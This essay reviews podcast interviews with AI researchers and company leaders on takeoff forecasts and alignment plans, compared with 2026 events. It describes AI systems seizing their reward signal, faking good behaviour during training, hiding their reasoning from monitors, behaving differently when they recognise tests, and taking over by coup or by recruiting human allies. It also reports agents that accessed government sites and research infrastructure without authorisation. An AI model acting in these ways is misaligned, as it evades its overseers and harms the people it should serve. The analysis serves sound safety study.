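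In that case, each doubling of computing power also doubles the number of AI researchers. Based on the historical figures, each doubling needs about 16% more research than the last, but with twice as many researchers it takes 58% as long. If one doubling takes a year, the next takes seven months and the one after that four. Shulman added that the speedup lasts only until some other input becomes the bottleneck.

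Shulman expected software to matter most at first, because companies can use better software at once on all the chips they already own, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. Patel doubted that programmers using an AI assistant amounted to a feedback loop, and asked what would. Shulman said it depends entirely on how much AI helps. A fax machine that makes office workers 0.1% more productive, he said, won't start an intelligence explosion. He would look for the point when AI makes researchers 50% or 100% more productive, which might cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from eight months to four. AIs could do this while still weaker than people in many ways, because they are cheap enough for a company to run thousands in place of one worker. He said an AI with no weaknesses compared to a human would arrive "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion".

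Patel then asked who would pay, since a model 10,000 times larger than GPT-4 could cost a trillion dollars or more to train. Shulman expected the revenue from each model to justify the next, and thought companies could reach a training cost of $100 billion using existing research budgets and chip factories. After that they would have to build new factories, and if AI still wasn't good enough to pay for them, progress would slow to the pace of general economic growth. He thought advanced AI was especially likely to arrive within ten years because companies can shift money and people into AI this quickly only once.

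In a highlights post, *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*, Shulman puts the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%, partly because he expected people to have much more time to prepare.

When Patel asked Christiano whether he and Shulman had found a crux, Christiano said they probably differed most in how uncertain they were. He imagined Shulman giving 60% to some extreme scenario that he himself would give 20% or 30%. He expected people and AIs to need each other's abilities for longer, which would make the takeoff more gradual, and he gave only even odds that software alone could drive an explosion.

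When Patel asked why an explosion might not be possible, Christiano said it continues only if doubling the research effort at least doubles what the AI researchers can produce. Past research on AI software seems to meet that condition easily, with efficiency rising roughly fourfold for each doubling of effort. But companies were buying far more hardware over the same years, and much of the research was about how to use it. Christiano expected the gains to run out much faster with a fixed stock of hardware. He believed Shulman agreed in principle and had thought more about the data than he had.

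This is close to a double crux, since both men's forecasts depend on the same quantity, which researchers could in principle measure. But Patel didn't ask what result would change Christiano's 50% estimate, and Shulman wasn't there to say whether he accepted the description.

### Timelines for a Dyson sphere

Patel asked Christiano when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of the energy of a star. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He took the question to mean using about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Patel gives the two percentages in his introduction to the episode without naming the event, which makes them easy to misread as forecasts of human-level AI. Christiano thought that for this to happen by 2030, AIs would have to be doing human jobs three or four years after the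 interview, in 2026 or 2027.

Christiano lowered his 40% estimate when Patel questioned him about it. Patel pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seemed to expect much faster progress, and asked Christiano for his reasoning. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a model four years later would be smart enough to replace people in most jobs. He gave the same odds that companies would have finished the "schlep", the tedious work of collecting data and changing how people work so that they could use such a model. He then reduced the estimate somewhat to account for slowdowns, deliberate or not.

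Patel asked how Christiano could give 50% for the first step within four years but only 40% for 2040. Christiano agreed that his reasoning pointed to something like 60%, and said he didn't know which figure he would endorse on reflection. Near the end, he said the 40% was probably out of date and should be higher, while the 15% still seemed about right.

Patel also asked Christiano what evidence would change his forecast. Christiano suggested growth in the economic value of AI, but warned that by the time the trend was clear, the world might be only a year or two from "the end of days". Patel objected that chimpanzees gradually becoming smarter would be worth almost nothing to an employer until they were nearly human. Christiano thought that well-trained, eager chimpanzees would be worth quite a lot. He added that the gap between chimpanzees and people is probably small compared to the gap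 between one generation of AI models and the next, so he expected the change to be "pretty abrupt". Yudkowsky could have agreed with that last point, which Christiano made only because Patel kept questioning him.

When Patel asked what was most likely to be wrong with the case for rapid progress, Christiano pointed to the length of tasks. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback on every word, while one learning to do a month-long job gets feedback on far fewer complete examples. He thought it plausible that training costs would rise in proportion to task length.

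### Evolution and gradient descent

Yudkowsky had used evolution to argue that training can produce goals its designers didn't want. When Patel asked Christiano whether he accepted such comparisons, Christiano talked almost entirely about how efficiently people and machines learn. He said evolution can be compared either to a training run that produces human beings or to a programmer who writes a learning algorithm, which then runs during each person's life. Pope had used the second comparison against Yudkowsky. Christiano said he relied on both, though he thought neither was that great.

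Christiano listed ways in which training a model differs from evolution and human learning. A genome holds far less information than a large neural network. Evolution did much more to optimize the brain for learning well over a lifetime than gradient descent does to optimize a model. People also need far less data than a model to become expert in something. He and Patel estimated that a synapse, a connection between two brain cells, carries about 10 billion bits of information in twenty years, which Christiano thought was probably less than current language models are trained on.

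Christiano had once compared products of evolution with human inventions, such as leaves with solar panels and eyes with cameras. Evolution's versions were often about a thousand times better for their cost or weight. He estimated that if machine learning is likewise 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient than the brain, matching a brain would take about 10^27 training operations. That is only fifty times the 2×10^25 that Patel had just given for GPT-4, so the comparison supported short timelines. The figure is very rough, and Christiano admitted that people would object to his choice of examples.

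Patel didn't return to the question of goals with Christiano. Christiano had touched on it with Filan, remarking that what evolution will make a creature want isn't exactly determined, and that training an AI may be similar. So on this point he was closer to Yudkowsky than the Patel interview suggests.

### From misalignment to takeover

Christiano described to Patel two ways a trained AI might turn against people. In the first, a company rewards an AI for behaviour that people rate highly, and the AI learns to look for whatever produces a high rating. After deployment, the most effective way to get one is to seize control of the ratings. In the second, the AI has an unrelated goal and behaves well only because it knows it is in training. He thought GPT-4 could already produce weak examples of the first, and that GPT-5 might produce compelling ones.

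Patel kept asking how such an AI would take over. Christiano thought the typical bad case starts with AIs writing the code, running the companies and trading mostly with each other. People understand less and less of this, and can only tell the AIs to get good results. The final failure might still be sudden, perhaps something like a military coup by the AIs that run the army. People wouldn't just switch them off, because that could mean disarming during a war. He thought most of the harm ultimately comes from many companies and countries being able to build AI, because competition pushes them to use systems they don't understand and then makes it hard to stop.

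When Patel asked about a takeover without killer robots, Christiano described a danger in holding back. If people agree not to let AIs fight wars, an AI that escapes and ignores the agreement has an advantage over them, and the advantage grows as AI improves. Christiano thought such an AI would almost certainly start by finding people to help it. Patel assumed it would have to trick them, but Christiano disagreed because a fair number of people might accept a takeover that wasn't certain to kill anyone.

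Patel reminded Christiano that he had once published a probability for that, and Christiano said he had given 50–50. He thought AIs would have little reason to kill people, since there are "not many atoms in humans" and AIs could take nearly everything while leaving most people alive. He also expected a civilisation of AIs with thousands of different wants to include some reluctance to murder. He added that an AI couldn't be sure it wasn't in a simulation run by people who had succeeded at alignment and planned to reward AIs that spared them.

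Yudkowsky claimed on Bankless that making an AI care about people even slightly would be as hard as making it care completely. Christiano disagrees and thinks that slight care could easily arise by accident. If he is right, extinction is much less likely than an AI takeover, although a takeover would still be a disaster for people who want to decide their own future.

### Whether alignment research speeds up AI

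Christiano had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they like. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money into AI. Patel asked whether inventing the technique had been worth it. Christiano acknowledged that making AI better aligned also helps companies sell it and dictators use it, because an AI that does what people want is more useful. But he thought alignment research reduces the risk of takeover enough to outweigh this.

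Patel asked several more times how Christiano weighed the two. Christiano said that the attention ChatGPT attracted was probably bad overall, though less bad than simply speeding up AI, because it got governments to start preparing earlier. Patel still didn't understand how the benefits and harms added up. Christiano explained that if the only reason to want slower progress were to have more time for alignment research, doing that research could never be a net loss. He said it could be a net loss only if the world was also getting safer in other ways, such as through better laws, and needed more time for those.

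Patel tested this by asking about a ten-year pause on all AI research, including alignment research. Christiano thought that would be quite good, because governments could use the time to set up rules and institutions. He also favoured an ordinary pause straight away, even though he expected companies to make up half to two thirds of the lost time afterwards. He thought a pause would do harm if chip makers kept building up hardware while research stopped. He said little of this in his first answer, but it matters for judging what he said three years later.

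### The forecasts in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the first of three lectures in Toronto, in the series that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Wells (2026) writes in *Driverless* that Christiano's most important sentence was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano meant a world in which AIs pursue their own goals and make the decisions, and in which even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

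A week later, speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano told Patel (2026) that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down. He said the risk of AI takeover over the same year looked more like 10% than 1%. He put the three-year risk near 50% if the companies took no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

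His timelines have shortened a great deal. In 2021 he told Filan there was a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would make most human work much faster and start taking over most jobs. In 2023 he gave two rounds of even odds, which implied a 25% chance of AI that could replace people in most jobs by about 2027, before allowing for slowdowns. In 2026 he gave a one-in-three chance of AI much better than people at almost everything by roughly the same date, which was then only a year away. None of these forecasts has been proved wrong, but he has moved steadily towards the people who expected AI sooner.

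Other evidence doesn't depend on his judgement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, METR found that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on a set of mostly software tasks, and that this had been doubling about every seven months.

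This bears on Christiano's worry in 2023 that training models for long tasks might be too expensive. Steady growth in time horizons counts against that worry, but the horizons are measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. Christiano's example was a month on the job, or roughly 160 working hours. If time horizons doubled every seven months, models would reach 160 hours a little over four years after March 2025, or sooner if progress sped up. Even then, METR's tasks don't require a model to learn a particular workplace as a new employee would.

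World output, meanwhile, is nowhere near doubling in four years. Patel raised a version of this point when he asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that AI progress had doubled. The economic test is now hard to reconcile with Christiano's forecast. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first, so takeoff would have been fast by his own definition. He could still be right that progress was continuous inside the laboratories, but most people would not have seen it in the economy.

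His views on alignment have changed less. He told Patel in 2026 that no current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope was that AIs would find the solution during the intelligence explosion. He had already told Filan in 2021 that AIs would do most of the alignment research. His account of takeover is also much the same. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him in Toronto on how an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other.

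He had already supported pausing in 2023, when he told Patel that each company should state in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what protections they would require, and should pause if it couldn't provide them. One of his examples was a company that had promised to protect its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, from theft and found that it couldn't. By 2026 he thought that the leading companies were in that position. He wanted them to halt work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence and the companies would no longer be able to slow down. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

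## Alignment plans that AI company leaders stated aloud, and what happened

In 2026 Christiano told Patel that the hope for controlling a superintelligence was that AIs would find out how during the intelligence explosion. OpenAI had already started a project with a deadline based on much the same hope. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Over the next ten months, Patel asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and John Schulman of OpenAI how they expected to keep very capable AI safe.

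Some of their answers are easier to check than others. Leike gave dates and a number. Schulman described what OpenAI might do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, came early. Amodei and Legg described methods they hoped would work, so the test is whether anyone can now use those methods to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

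In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike told Daniel Filan that OpenAI wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. His team had about 20 people, and he didn't expect them to do it alone. They planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, make sure they could trust it, and run many copies. The copies would work out how to align a better version of themselves, which would then do the same, until one could align superintelligence.

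Leike divided alignment research into ordinary engineering (such as setting up and running experiments) and deciding which experiments are worth running. He expected the rest of the industry to automate the engineering anyway and saw his team's job as automating the decisions. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because people who do only one task in a hundred can get through about a hundred times as much research.

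The plan depends on people being able to tell whether the AI's research is any good. Leike thought they could, because it is easier to judge alignment research than to produce it. Patel had made the same argument to Yudkowsky three months earlier, without convincing him. In Leike's more detailed version, one AI writes a program, a second AI points to a bug, and a person only has to confirm that the bug is there. This is a simple form of scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help judge work that is too hard for them to check directly.

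Leike also had a way to measure whether the second AI was leaving known problems out of its critiques. Researchers take a good answer and plant a subtle flaw in it. They train a copy of the model to tell the two versions apart, and separately ask the model to criticise the flawed one. Suppose the trained copy picks out the flawed version nine times in ten, but the model mentions the flaw in only five of ten critiques. The model then has information about flaws that it isn't reporting. Leike said a large gap between these rates would be very worrying, and a small one somewhat reassuring.

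Filan worried that people could accidentally train an AI to write criticisms that merely sound good to them, then use it to train another AI with the same fault. Leike agreed that whether this would happen was one of the main things his team had to find out. He proposed training a model to deceive people for a harmless purpose, such as getting someone to say a catchphrase, and seeing whether the checks detected the deception.

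Filan asked Leike, in three different ways, what problems OpenAI would have left to solve if it already knew how to trust an AI that can do alignment research. Such an AI has to be creative, make plans and understand deception very well. The first time, Leike said this was an empirical question, since it's hard to know in what order models will gain new skills. The second time, he said he wasn't sure he understood the question. The third time, he said the AI would solve the alignment of systems much smarter than people, probably with methods quite unlike today's. He mentioned mathematical guarantees as a possibility, but said he didn't know what the methods would look like and didn't think anyone did.

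It is a reasonable answer, since people can still check some of the work of an AI about as clever as they are. But it shows a gap that was easy to miss in the announcement, because OpenAI had set a four-year deadline for the whole problem and Leike could describe an approach only to the first part.

Leike gave a second interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked on behalf of a sceptical listener whether the promised 20% might soon be a small share of OpenAI's computing power, since it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023 and the company kept buying more. Leike replied that the 20% was of everything the company owned or had ordered, which was a lot, and that it should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, not with spending on more capable models. He added that the computing power was for solving the problem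 and not necessarily for his team, since another team might end up using much of it to run the methods at scale.

That makes the promise much harder to check than it looked. OpenAI hadn't published how much computing power it had, and it could count other teams' work toward the promise. Leike was confident that he could get more computing power if he had a good plan for using it.

### The end of the team

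Filan asked what would happen if the team had not succeeded by 2027. Leike replied, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal." He added that the team was accountable to the public.

The team didn't last long enough to do that. Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, hours after Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Leike joined Anthropic to continue similar research. OpenAI put Schulman in charge of its alignment work, but he also left for Anthropic in August.

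Leike had also told Filan where the project should be after two and three years. The table compares those milestones with what OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company had or expected to have.

| Date | Leike's schedule in 2023 | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, leaving mostly engineering | The team had been gone for a year |
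| Mid-2026 | Automated alignment researcher mostly finished | In September 2026, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction |
| Mid-2027 | Core technical problem of aligning superintelligence solved | Automated AI researcher planned for March 2028 |

Leike had said that if the models weren't good enough to do research by 2026, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", because the danger would also be further away. His team had tried GPT-4 and found it of no real use. This excuse covers only a little of the delay. By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI labour for every day of their own, and the company had already had to restrict its newest models for safety reasons.

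OpenAI's figures also bear on Leike's two kinds of work. Its AI agents were writing code, running experiments and fixing broken infrastructure, which he expected the industry to automate without his help. High-level planning, which the Superalignment team was supposed to automate, was still a minimal fraction of their output. That fraction may understate planning's importance, because a decision takes fewer words than a program. But people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the level of automation was far below 99.9%.

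OpenAI kept the plan after the team ended, but changed its priorities. In 2023 Leike was willing to accept a less capable AI researcher if that made it easier to trust, because it would work only for OpenAI and wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. In 2026 OpenAI was building a general AI researcher and said it could also do alignment research. The company acknowledged that it didn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs develop their own successors. The date by which Leike had hoped to have the answer was then less than a year away.

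### What a pause would wait for

*John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel's interview with Schulman on the Dwarkesh Podcast, came out the same week Leike resigned. Schulman led the team that turns OpenAI's raw models into usable assistants. He agreed it would be reasonable to plan for AGI arriving very soon, so Patel asked what the plan was.

Schulman said that OpenAI might slow down training and deployment until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. Patel pointed out that other companies would have similar systems by then. Schulman said the companies would need to agree on limits, or each would cut corners to stay ahead. He thought an agreement was possible because so few companies could afford to train the largest models. When Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for, Schulman listed things they could pause. Patel asked again, and Schulman said, "I don't have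 a good answer to that."

OpenAI had published a partial answer. Under its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, it would stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards, so a pause would last until better safeguards brought the risk down. But the framework applied only to OpenAI's own models, judged one at a time, and didn't cover what would happen once several companies had AGI and had all agreed to wait. Patel exposed this gap in a few minutes by asking what came next.

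Schulman gave a better answer when pressed on what would count as proof of safety. He said he would test a model in simulated conditions harsher than real use, have people try to make it misbehave, and monitor it with other systems after release. He hoped each model would be only slightly more capable than the last, so that companies could slow down if something looked frightening.

What OpenAI did in 2026 was fairly close to what Schulman had said it would do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained to work on its own for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI cut off access and wrote new tests. Then, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it paused part of the training of its latest models for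 two weeks.

In September OpenAI paused training again, after its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

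Schulman had foreseen this kind of trouble but wasn't very worried about it. He told Patel that an AI asked to write an app was unlikely to decide it had to take over the world first, and that training on human approval felt very safe. But he acknowledged that a model using tools to carry out a long series of actions might do "wacky things." He wanted many tests during that kind of training, but the tests OpenAI had in July weren't enough.

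Getting companies to agree proved harder. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) shows why rivals might not agree. Altman had said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might call for a pause. The leading companies signed a joint letter about the pace of development, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Schulman was right that only a few companies would have to agree, but he hadn't considered that each might think only the others had a problem.

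A pause in one place can also speed up work in another. In early August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where staff could run it. Over the following week, computing power for that class of models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose share rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures, which OpenAI published, imply that the combined total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that any discussion of the pace of AI has to cover what happens to the idle chips.

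OpenAI had said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists new measures that include training its most advanced models without live internet access and a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had also begun to require written safety arguments, with evidence, before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

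OpenAI's eventual answer to Patel's question was modest. It waited until it could contain its models better and stop them faster, which took eleven days. Nobody could have said how long it would take to learn how to give the models the right goals, and OpenAI didn't wait for that.

### Looking inside the model

Amodei described a different kind of plan to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023. It relied on interpretability, the attempt to work out what the computations inside a neural network do. He compared interpretability to an X-ray. Training changes a model, and ordinary tests show how it behaves in the situations testers thought to try, but interpretability might show what it would do in other situations.

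Amodei stressed that nobody should train a model to look good on the X-ray. A model trained that way might learn to pass the examination without becoming any safer. Leike made the same distinction between training methods and checking methods when he spoke to Wiblin, so the two companies' plans agreed on this point.

Patel asked what Amodei would have to see inside a future model to be satisfied that it was aligned. "We don't know enough to know that yet," Amodei said. Patel said that economists could study restaurants, tourism and bakeries in detail and still not know whether a recession was coming, and asked why understanding small pieces of a network would reveal whether it wants to kill us. Amodei replied that researchers might not need every detail. They might look for broad signs, such as a model whose internal plans differ greatly from what it tells people, much as a brain scan can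 predict better than chance whether somebody is a psychopath. He said he didn't know whether this was possible.

Amodei was much clearer about what would change his mind. He refused to give probabilities for how hard alignment is, and said he would rather ask what could shift them. He would conclude that it was very difficult if the X-ray showed that removing one problem tends to create another. He also said that seeing a dangerous goal form inside a model would persuade him far more than the abstract argument that AIs will tend to seek power. This is a crux, and he volunteered it before Patel had got him to commit to anything. It is probably not a double crux with Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is clear without that evidence.

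Amodei hoped that within two to three years, by August 2026 at the latest, people would be better at telling when models are good and when they are bad. In April 2025 he set a more precise goal with a later date, writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic wanted to be able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. There has been progress of the kind he described. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers found internal activity linked to recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so ordinary testing alone would have made it look safer than it was.

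Amodei's forecast came true on a loose reading, because researchers can now diagnose some things they couldn't in 2023, but they still don't have a result that would certify a model as safe. When Amodei returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he and Patel talked about computing power, profits, regulation and China. Neither interpretability nor alignment appears in the episode's seven chapter titles.

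### Checking how a model reasons

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, from October 2023, that trying to limit a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, so people would have to make it ethical from the start. He observed that people facing a difficult moral decision consider their options, the consequences of each and which is right, rather than doing the first thing that comes to mind. He wanted AI systems to reason the same way before acting, whereas the models of 2023 mostly answered without such reasoning.

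Patel said this didn't address the main worry. People who fear misaligned AI expect it to understand the effects of its actions perfectly well and to care about the wrong ones. Legg answered that the system would also need to understand ethics very well. Patel replied that a model that has read Mao understands Maoist ethics too, and asked how anyone would make it follow the ethics they had chosen. Legg said people would specify the principles. When Patel asked how they would make sure the system followed them, Legg said, "We have to check it as it's doing it."

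Legg first proposed a system that is safe because it reasons well about ethics, but his plan came to depend on people reading its reasoning to check whether it is safe. Patel asked whether rewarding a model for appearing ethical might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that this was a danger and thought checking the reasoning was more robust than rewarding the result.

The same problem had come up when Filan asked Leike about Sutskever, who reportedly kept asking a computer scientist for a mathematical definition of love and goodness. Leike explained that Sutskever wanted to know whether a model loves humanity. He said GPT-4 could already argue a moral question from several philosophical positions, and the difficulty was getting a model to act on what it understood. Neither Leike nor Legg had a method for doing this, although Leike stated the problem more directly.

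The first half of Legg's forecast came true quickly. From 2024 onwards, companies trained models to work through a problem in writing before answering, which gave people written reasoning to check. OpenAI now has automated tools that monitor for trouble and alert its staff within 30 minutes. The staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune (2026).

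The second half has gone less well. Fortune also cites research, some of it from Anthropic, in which a model's written reasoning did not always accurately reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew about this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

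Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had given a similar warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper that Legg and Pachocki signed. They argued that reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile but will miss some misbehaviour, and that the opportunity could disappear as companies change how they build and train models. They recommended using it alongside other safety methods.

In 2023 Legg wanted to rely on this check for systems well beyond human ability, but it may stop working before systems reach that level. Later events gave more support to his doubts about containment. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It still responded mostly by improving containment and monitoring, because it had no reliable way to make a model ethical from the start.

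### Whether it is fair to hold them to it

Someone thinking aloud in a long interview isn't committing to a plan. Legg called his idea possibly naive and said it was his own view, not Google DeepMind's. Schulman was answering a hypothetical question about AGI arriving within a year, which he said he didn't expect. Amodei told Patel that people love to propose broad plans, but that everybody is really figuring this out as they go. He thought researchers learn most by trying methods on real models and seeing what goes wrong, and anyone who works that way should expect to change their plan.

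This is a good defence of Legg and Amodei. It is a weaker defence of Schulman, because Patel showed that he had no explanation of what a pause was for, rather than that he had made a bad prediction. Schulman was a founder of OpenAI, and his team trained its assistants. The defence hardly applies to Leike, who was explaining a goal and a share of computing power that OpenAI had already announced in writing. He had invited criticism of the plan and was open about the parts nobody knew how to do. OpenAI failed to keep the team and, if Fortune's sources were right, to supply the computing power, and neither failure was a matter of scientific uncertainty.

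Leike had worried about something like this in 2023, though he was thinking of a finished model. He described to Filan a hypothetical company that could make a billion dollars a week by releasing a system that is probably aligned, though a few experts are still worried. As the experts keep asking for another week, the pressure to release it grows. His remedy was to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is, so that nobody would have to argue about it.

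Sutskever expected the pressure to reverse eventually. In November 2025, by then running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once their models began to feel powerful. OpenAI's pauses less than a year later fit that prediction well. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had gone where they shouldn't, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to have the methods ready before anyone needed them.

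## What AI company researchers revealed about scaling

Patel also asked his guests from AI companies how models get better. They know things about this that outsiders don't, including tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up from experience and never write down. Most of his questions were about scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Shulman's and Christiano's forecasts depend mostly on money and chips if scaling keeps working, but if it stops, somebody has to find new methods before those forecasts can come true.

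An interview is likely to bring out such knowledge. A paper usually needs a finished result, but a speaker can describe failed experiments, and Patel can ask what a vague phrase means. It also helps when the speakers know each other. Patel told Sholto Douglas, then at Google, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic that his essay on scaling had drawn heavily on conversations with them.

But staff have promised to keep secrets, and executives have to recruit people and raise money. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, from August 2023, Amodei said that Anthropic had found changes to its models' design that were worth as much as extra computing power, and that it told each one only to the employees who needed to know. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why he didn't expect to run out of training data, Amodei said there were reasons he shouldn't go into, so listeners couldn't check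 his conclusion.

### The bending curve

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 50% after the first three words, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 10%, the loss would be 2.30. Companies report the average loss over many tokens, which they also call log-perplexity.

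Amodei told Patel that a model's average loss was sometimes predictable "to several significant figures", but that nobody could say at what loss a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to weather forecasting, where averages are much easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Later in the interview he said that the scaling laws were starting to bend. He thought that as they did, each remaining bit of accuracy would matter more, and that the last few might separate a physics paper by Einstein from one by another physicist.

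The arithmetic behind this remark comes from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It estimates E at 1.69. This is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other estimates are A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training compute is proportional to N times D. The table starts with DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, and multiplies its parameters and tokens by the same factor.

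| Computing power | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Improvement on previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of the remaining loss above 1.69, so each improvement is smaller than the one before. A thousandfold increase raises the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token from 14.4% to 16.9%, a gain that sounds too small to justify the money.

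A small drop in average loss could still matter a great deal. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the step on which a proof depends, and that a larger model raises the probability of getting it right from 1% to 50%. The loss on that token falls by 3.9, but the average falls by only 0.004. Earlier in the interview, Amodei said that if scaling ever stopped working, his explanation would be that the rare tokens that matter most count for too little in the loss, so training neglects them. The same arithmetic supports that worry. You can't tell from the formula whether larger models will learn these tokens or training will neglect them.

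Very little of this was new in 2023. DeepMind's formula includes the bend, and OpenAI had reported in March that it could predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. Amodei said the bend was no secret, because several companies had published it. His own contribution was the guess about how valuable the last bits of accuracy would be.

That guess has held up well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported OpenAI's losses on a fixed set of text that its models hadn't trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from 40% to 47%. (OpenAI used different text from DeepMind, so its losses don't fit into the table.) Some of the mathematical ability must come from later training, but a small improvement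 in prediction clearly accompanied a large improvement in what the models could do.

Amodei was also right that abilities are hard to predict from loss. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki now expects more "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't say which ones, so his prediction will be hard to score.

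### Failed experiments and research taste

Douglas was more informative about how research gets done. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024, he explained that researchers have long lists of ideas and test them first on small models. They plot the results and guess whether the trend will hold for a model that is too expensive to train as a test. Sometimes it doesn't, and a change that helps small models can make large ones worse. Patel suggested that behind every smooth curve in a published report there must be a "graveyard" of runs that went flat, and Douglas agreed.

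He concluded that his colleagues were short of computing power and of taste, by which he meant judgement about which ideas to pursue when the evidence is poor. They were less short of programmers. If they had needed more, he said, Google could have moved thousands of its software engineers onto Gemini, its main AI model.

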